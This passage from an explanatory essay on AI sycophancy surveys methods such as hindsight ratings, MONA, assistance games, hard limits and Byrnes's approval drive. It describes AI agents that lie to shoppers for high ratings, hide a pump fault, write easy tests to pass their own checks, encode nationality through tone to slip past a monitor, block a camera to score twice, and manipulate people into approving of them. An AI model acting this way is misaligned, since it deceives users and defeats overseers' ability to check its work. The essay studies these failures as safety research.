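This arrangement breaks LeCun's rule that the intrinsic cost must not learn, but it arguably serves the rule's purpose better than a frozen formula would. The definition of harm stays the same, while the network that recognizes harm adapts as the features change. However, something outside the agent must keep measuring the true cost. A simulator or a thermometer does this automatically, but nothing comparable exists for measuring whether advice is good.

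### Fixed costs that still contain approval

Designers can easily confuse a fixed cost with one that is free of human approval, but these are separate properties:

| | Without ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A 90-degree limit on the bearing | A frozen detector of praise, trained on people's labels |
| Trainable | A critic that forecasts the bearing's temperature | A critic trained on the manager's ratings |

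LeCun's rule separates the top row from the bottom one, but the columns matter more for sycophancy. To tell which column a term belongs in, an auditor needs to know its history as well as its formula. If the engineer took the 90-degree limit from the bearing's data sheet, the manager's opinion played no part in it. But if she first set the limit at 80 and he complained about the alarms until she raised it to 90, the new limit came from his dislike of bad news, even though the formula is the same and just as fixed.

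## Ways to use human judgement without rewarding flattery

A designer who can't write a formula for good advice has to base part of the cost function on people's judgement. She can still choose when people judge and how the agent uses their answers, and some choices leave the agent much less to gain from flattery. The agreement penalty keeps ordinary ratings and corrects the score afterwards. Other approaches change how people judge or what the agent does with their judgements.

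### Rating after the consequences

The plant manager preferred the honest report once a month had passed and he could see that it had saved his pump. Collecting ratings that way is slow, and some pumps would have to fail. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, suggest simulating the consequences instead. (The name is short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.) Their method has four steps:

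1. The AI gives its advice.
2. A real or simulated user decides what to do.
3. A world model predicts what follows from that decision.
4. The rater sees the prediction as well as the conversation, and only then rates the advice.

In step 3, the designer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input, so the agent can't make the prediction more favorable by sounding confident. The world model can still be wrong about the bearing. LeCun's agents would already have a world model for planning, so a developer could also use it to make this prediction.

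Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and students. In the shopping test, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the features of the three products. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who pays $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,200 gets 0.8.

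After training on immediate ratings, a small Llama model falsely told customers that televisions had 8K resolution. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. After training on hindsight ratings, the same model had a satisfaction rating of 0.41, and its customers' utility was 0.18. Even when the small model itself was used to predict the outcomes, utility reached 0.12.

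A larger language model supplied all the training ratings, so these figures don't show how human raters would have behaved. The researchers did test the finished chatbots on people, though. They recruited 200 participants, who each shopped with one of two versions of a newer Llama model:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
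| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a company that collected only immediate ratings could not have told which one was misleading its customers.

This is good evidence that hindsight reduces false reassurance when the full truth comes out soon, but weaker evidence about other kinds of sycophancy. One benchmark measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, and lower scores are better. The model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

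The chatbot in the shop also could not hide the outcome, because the experimenters told each buyer whether the product met the requirement. But the agent at the plant could hide its fault by moving work to a standby pump. Simulation is a partial answer, since a designer can show raters things that the manager would never see, such as the predicted state of the bearing. In the shop, giving the simulated raters full information aligned satisfaction with utility. But a planner may exploit errors in the simulation, as the robot arm did with its imagined grasps. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, complicated processes, which would probably include advice about leaving a job.

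### Approving one step at a time

An agent that gains from later ratings also gains from influencing them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive by leaving later rewards out of the agent's objective. The method comes from Google DeepMind, and its name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action a in state s to maximize

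r(s, a) + expected later rewards

whereas MONA maximizes

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to help.

Suppose the agent at the plant first decides whether to move work to the standby pump, and then talks to the manager. His approval is 0.4 for moving the work and 0.5 for leaving it where it is (all figures here are invented). If the agent moves the work, this hides the fault, and its reassurance will get 0.95. If it doesn't, reassurance will get 0.8 and an honest report 0.4. An agent that adds up its rewards gets 0.4 + 0.95 = 1.35 for concealing the fault and at most 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 otherwise, so it conceals the fault. A MONA agent compares only 0.5 with 0.4 and leaves the work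 where it is. But when it talks to the manager, it compares 0.8 with 0.4 and reassures him.

MONA removes the reward for setting up a later deception. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't stop a chatbot from choosing a single flattering reply. It also leaves an incentive to make the overseer think that a step will turn out well.

The researchers tested this in three tasks. The MONA agents and the ordinary agents received the same reward for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

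In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. The ordinary agent learned to write easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. The MONA agent passed fewer of its own tests but did better on a separate set that it never saw.

In the second experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewrite. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through its tone. When a teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the rewrite called her finances sound if she was Welsh and worrying if she was English.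 The MONA agent didn't do this, and it scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

The third task is the closest to planning. An agent on a small grid had to push one block into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected the block going in. By using a second block to obstruct the camera, the agent could push both in and score twice. The researchers calculated the agent's best behaviour from a complete model of the grid and varied how many steps ahead it optimized. An agent that looked one step ahead and relied on approval for the rest did the task properly, while agents that looked far enough ahead obstructed the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but even with large errors, some lookahead distances gave good performance without cheating.

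A developer could use the same idea in LeCun's design by having the agent plan only a few steps ahead and training the critic to predict an overseer's approval of the state at the end of those steps. This would defeat much of the design's purpose, since LeCun wants agents that plan far ahead.

A MONA agent also misses good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low score. A MONA agent can still outperform its overseers to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately measures how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent will do at least as well as that expert. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time, because people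 could still catch and correct those systems' mistakes.

Farquhar and colleagues also object to hindsight ratings. In another version of the loan task, they based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The agent learned to influence the copy through its tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. They conclude that approval should not depend on real outcomes, and that designers should address flattery in single replies by other means, such as helping overseers judge better.

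Both groups are right about the cases they tested. A shopping chatbot can lie about a television but can't change it, so showing raters the outcome removes the reward for lying. An agent that controls pumps and instruments can change what raters see later, so judging its steps beforehand is safer. A designer can't easily use both protections for the same decision, because MONA works only if the overseer judges before the outcome is known.

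### Treating judgements as evidence

In both of these methods, the agent still tries to get a high score. In an assistance game, it instead tries to achieve what the person wants without knowing exactly what that is. The person and the agent share a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the agent's action, and θ is the goal, which only the person knows. Everything the person does or says is evidence about θ, so the agent has a reason to ask when it is unsure. It gains nothing by tricking the person into approving, because approval doesn't change θ.

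Until recently, researchers had solved such games only for a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the house can have more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. Only the player can see the target design. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

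The assistant uses a network that predicts which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next. It then searches through possible actions, much as AlphaGo's successors do. In one case, it built the walls of a house too high. When the player broke a block at the top, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

With a simulated player, the new assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated a human helper built about 3%. Human participants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

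In another experiment, the assistant did just as well when it skipped the search and used only the quick policy it had learned from searching. This is encouraging for the quick mode in LeCun's design, at least for speed.

Inverse reward design applies similar reasoning to a hand-written reward formula. The agent treats the formula as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. If an engineer wrote the 90-degree limit to prevent overheating, the limit is poor evidence of how she feels about cracks. An agent that finds a crack should be cautious or ask her, rather than assume the crack is harmless because the formula omits it.

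#### When the agent misunderstands how people err

To learn a person's goal from what he says, an agent needs a model of how his goals and beliefs lead him to say it. Suppose the agent at the plant warns the manager about the bearing and he tells it to stop fussing. Either he cares little about breakdowns, or he cares but wrongly trusts the pump. The agent starts out 80% sure that he cares about breakdowns. It expects a manager who cares little to dismiss the warning 90% of the time.

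If the agent knows that managers can be wrong about their pumps, it might expect one who cares to dismiss the warning 70% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

P(he cares | dismissal) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.76

so the agent has good reason to try again with clearer evidence. If it assumes instead that he knows the state of the bearing, it might expect a manager who cares to dismiss the warning only 10% of the time. The result is then

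(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

The agent treats a second dismissal as new evidence, so the figure drops to 0.05. It concludes that he doesn't mind breakdowns and stops warning him.

The agent goes along with a false belief, much as a flatterer would, even though it isn't seeking approval. It treats an error as a preference, as did the system that learned its weights from the manager's satisfaction. Assuming that people are nearly always wrong wouldn't solve this, because the agent would then ignore a manager who understood the risk and accepted it.

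Laidlaw and colleagues found that even how people build houses in a game is hard to model accurately. Two models that assumed players act almost perfectly finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. Models that only imitated recordings of five players finished 8% to 10%. The best models combined imitation with planning and came within a few percentage points of real players.

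The Minecraft experiments are good evidence that assistance games can work with many possible goals, but they provide little evidence about flattery. The players could see the design they were building, so they had no false beliefs about it that the assistant could go along with.

For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play the user and another judge whether the user's task was complete. An assistant that fooled the user would still get a low reward from the judge. This works only if the judge is harder to fool than the user, but the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often sided with users who were wrong. Coding assistants are an easier case because developers can check their work with tests that the user never sees.

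### Hand-written limits around a rated cost

Engineers could also write strict limits for the harms they can measure and use ratings for everything else. The agent would then minimize

C = 1 − predicted rating, subject to predicted damage ≤ L

where L is the most damage that the engineers will accept from any one plan.

Suppose these agents advise 100 managers, each with a faulty pump he thinks is sound. All of them would rate reassurance above an honest report. The predicted damage from saying nothing is spread evenly from 0 for the mildest fault to 1 for the worst. With no limit, the agents reassure all 100 managers, and the damage totals about 50. With the limit L at 0.2, they can reassure only the 20 managers with the mildest faults, which cause 0.1 each on average, or 2 in total.

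With a limit of L, the agents flatter 100L managers and the total damage is 50L². Halving the limit halves the flattery and cuts the damage to a quarter, so the limit is very good at preventing serious harm but does much less to make the agents honest. Setting L to zero would prevent all of this flattery, but the agents might then be unable to do anything, because almost any real plan carries some risk.

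These figures also depend on the agents predicting damage correctly, and the limits cover only the kinds of damage engineers thought of. If a manager asks what the agent thinks of his speech to the board, the limits on bearings and temperatures don't apply, and the agent will say whatever gets the best rating.

Farquhar and colleagues consider limits a sensible precaution, such as preventing a computer-using agent from permanently deleting files. They think limits work best where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to bring about any given result. In most real settings there are many ways, so an agent that can't delete a file could still overwrite it with nonsense.

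### Building in a wish for approval

Byrnes, who criticized the frozen praise detector, thinks the wish to please also produces much that is good in people, whereas the approaches above treat it only as a problem. In 2025 he proposed that the human brain has an innate drive called Approval Reward. It makes a person feel good when someone she likes or admires seems to feel good about her, and bad when that person seems to disapprove. He traces several motives to this drive, including seeking credit, avoiding blame, wanting to be liked and following social norms. He also blames it for sycophancy and sugar-coated news. The brain circuit behind it is still hypothetical.

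The drive also works when nobody is watching. Byrnes argues that imagining an admired person's reaction gives a weaker version of the same reward, which people experience as pride. He guesses that a typical person does this thousands of times a day, often without noticing.

Pride of this kind can make someone more honest. Suppose a maintenance engineer learned her trade from someone who never hid a fault. She may report a cracked pump bearing to a manager who will resent it, because she cares how her old teacher would see her. The reward she gets from pride doesn't depend on what the manager believes about the pump, so it would pass the belief-changing test.

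#### A simulation of learned values

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated something similar in *Value Internalization*. Their agent moves around a five-by-five grid with a few obstacles. A simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square, and each step forward subtracts 0.045. If the square is five steps away, the trip is worth 0.4 − 0.225 = 0.175 with the caregiver present and −0.225 without. An ordinary learning agent stopped going to the square soon after the caregiver left.

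The researchers then gave the agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplied its own predictions as rewards after the caregiver left. The agent's total reward was

U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

where R_e comes from the environment, R_s from the caregiver and R_i from the internal network. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With the network, the agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It also went on learning from its internal rewards in grids with five obstacles, after the caregiver had trained it with only one. In a version with two players, the caregiver rewarded the agent for moving a boulder out of the other player's way, and the agent internalized this helpful behaviour too.

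When the researchers trained the internal network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. In one case it learned to move in a loop that the network wrongly rewarded.

The simulation shows that behaviour learned from a person's approval can continue after that person is gone, but not that the behaviour will be honest. The internal network is a reward model, and the simulated caregiver saw everything and never made a mistake. A network that learned from the plant manager's reactions would keep rewarding reassurance after he retired.

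#### Byrnes's doubts about machines

Byrnes has similar doubts about giving Approval Reward to an AI. In notes from 2026, he considers a future AI that plans and learns somewhat like the human brain. He expects it to flatter people if it wants immediate approval. If it wants their approval in the long run, a powerful version might manipulate them until they adored it. Pride in being helpful wouldn't solve the problem, because most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps pressing a disagreement.

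Byrnes also worries that an AI would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. Seeming honest is easier to learn because anything the AI does that wins people's approval has made a good impression, whether or not it was honest. Some human honesty may also depend on a slight fear of being caught, which an AI much cleverer than the people around it would have no reason to feel. He argues both sides of this point and concludes that some kinds of pride could survive such an imbalance of power, but not automatically.

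Byrnes prefers to start from a different drive. An AI that disliked being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain things clearly and honestly, then take pride in doing the same. It would still want some approval from real people, partly because it is supposed to share what it learns with them. It would tell the manager about his bearing because it took pride in getting things right. Byrnes has only a rough idea of how to build such an AI and expects the plan to fail, but he likes the alternatives even less.

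The five approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Who judges | When | What the agent could gain by pleasing | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings | Raters who see the outcome | After a real or simulated outcome | Good ratings for harm that stays hidden | Time, or independence from a simulator's mistakes |
| Step approval | An overseer | Before the outcome | A better mark for a single flattering reply | Good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
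| Judgements as evidence | The user | Throughout the task | Nothing directly, but it may mistake the user's errors for wishes | Simplicity, since it needs an accurate model of people |
| Limits and ratings | Engineers for the limits, raters for the rest | Limits beforehand, ratings during training | Better ratings wherever the limits allow | Some useful plans that break a limit |
| A wish for approval | People whom the agent admires, present or imagined | At any time | Approval itself | Predictability |
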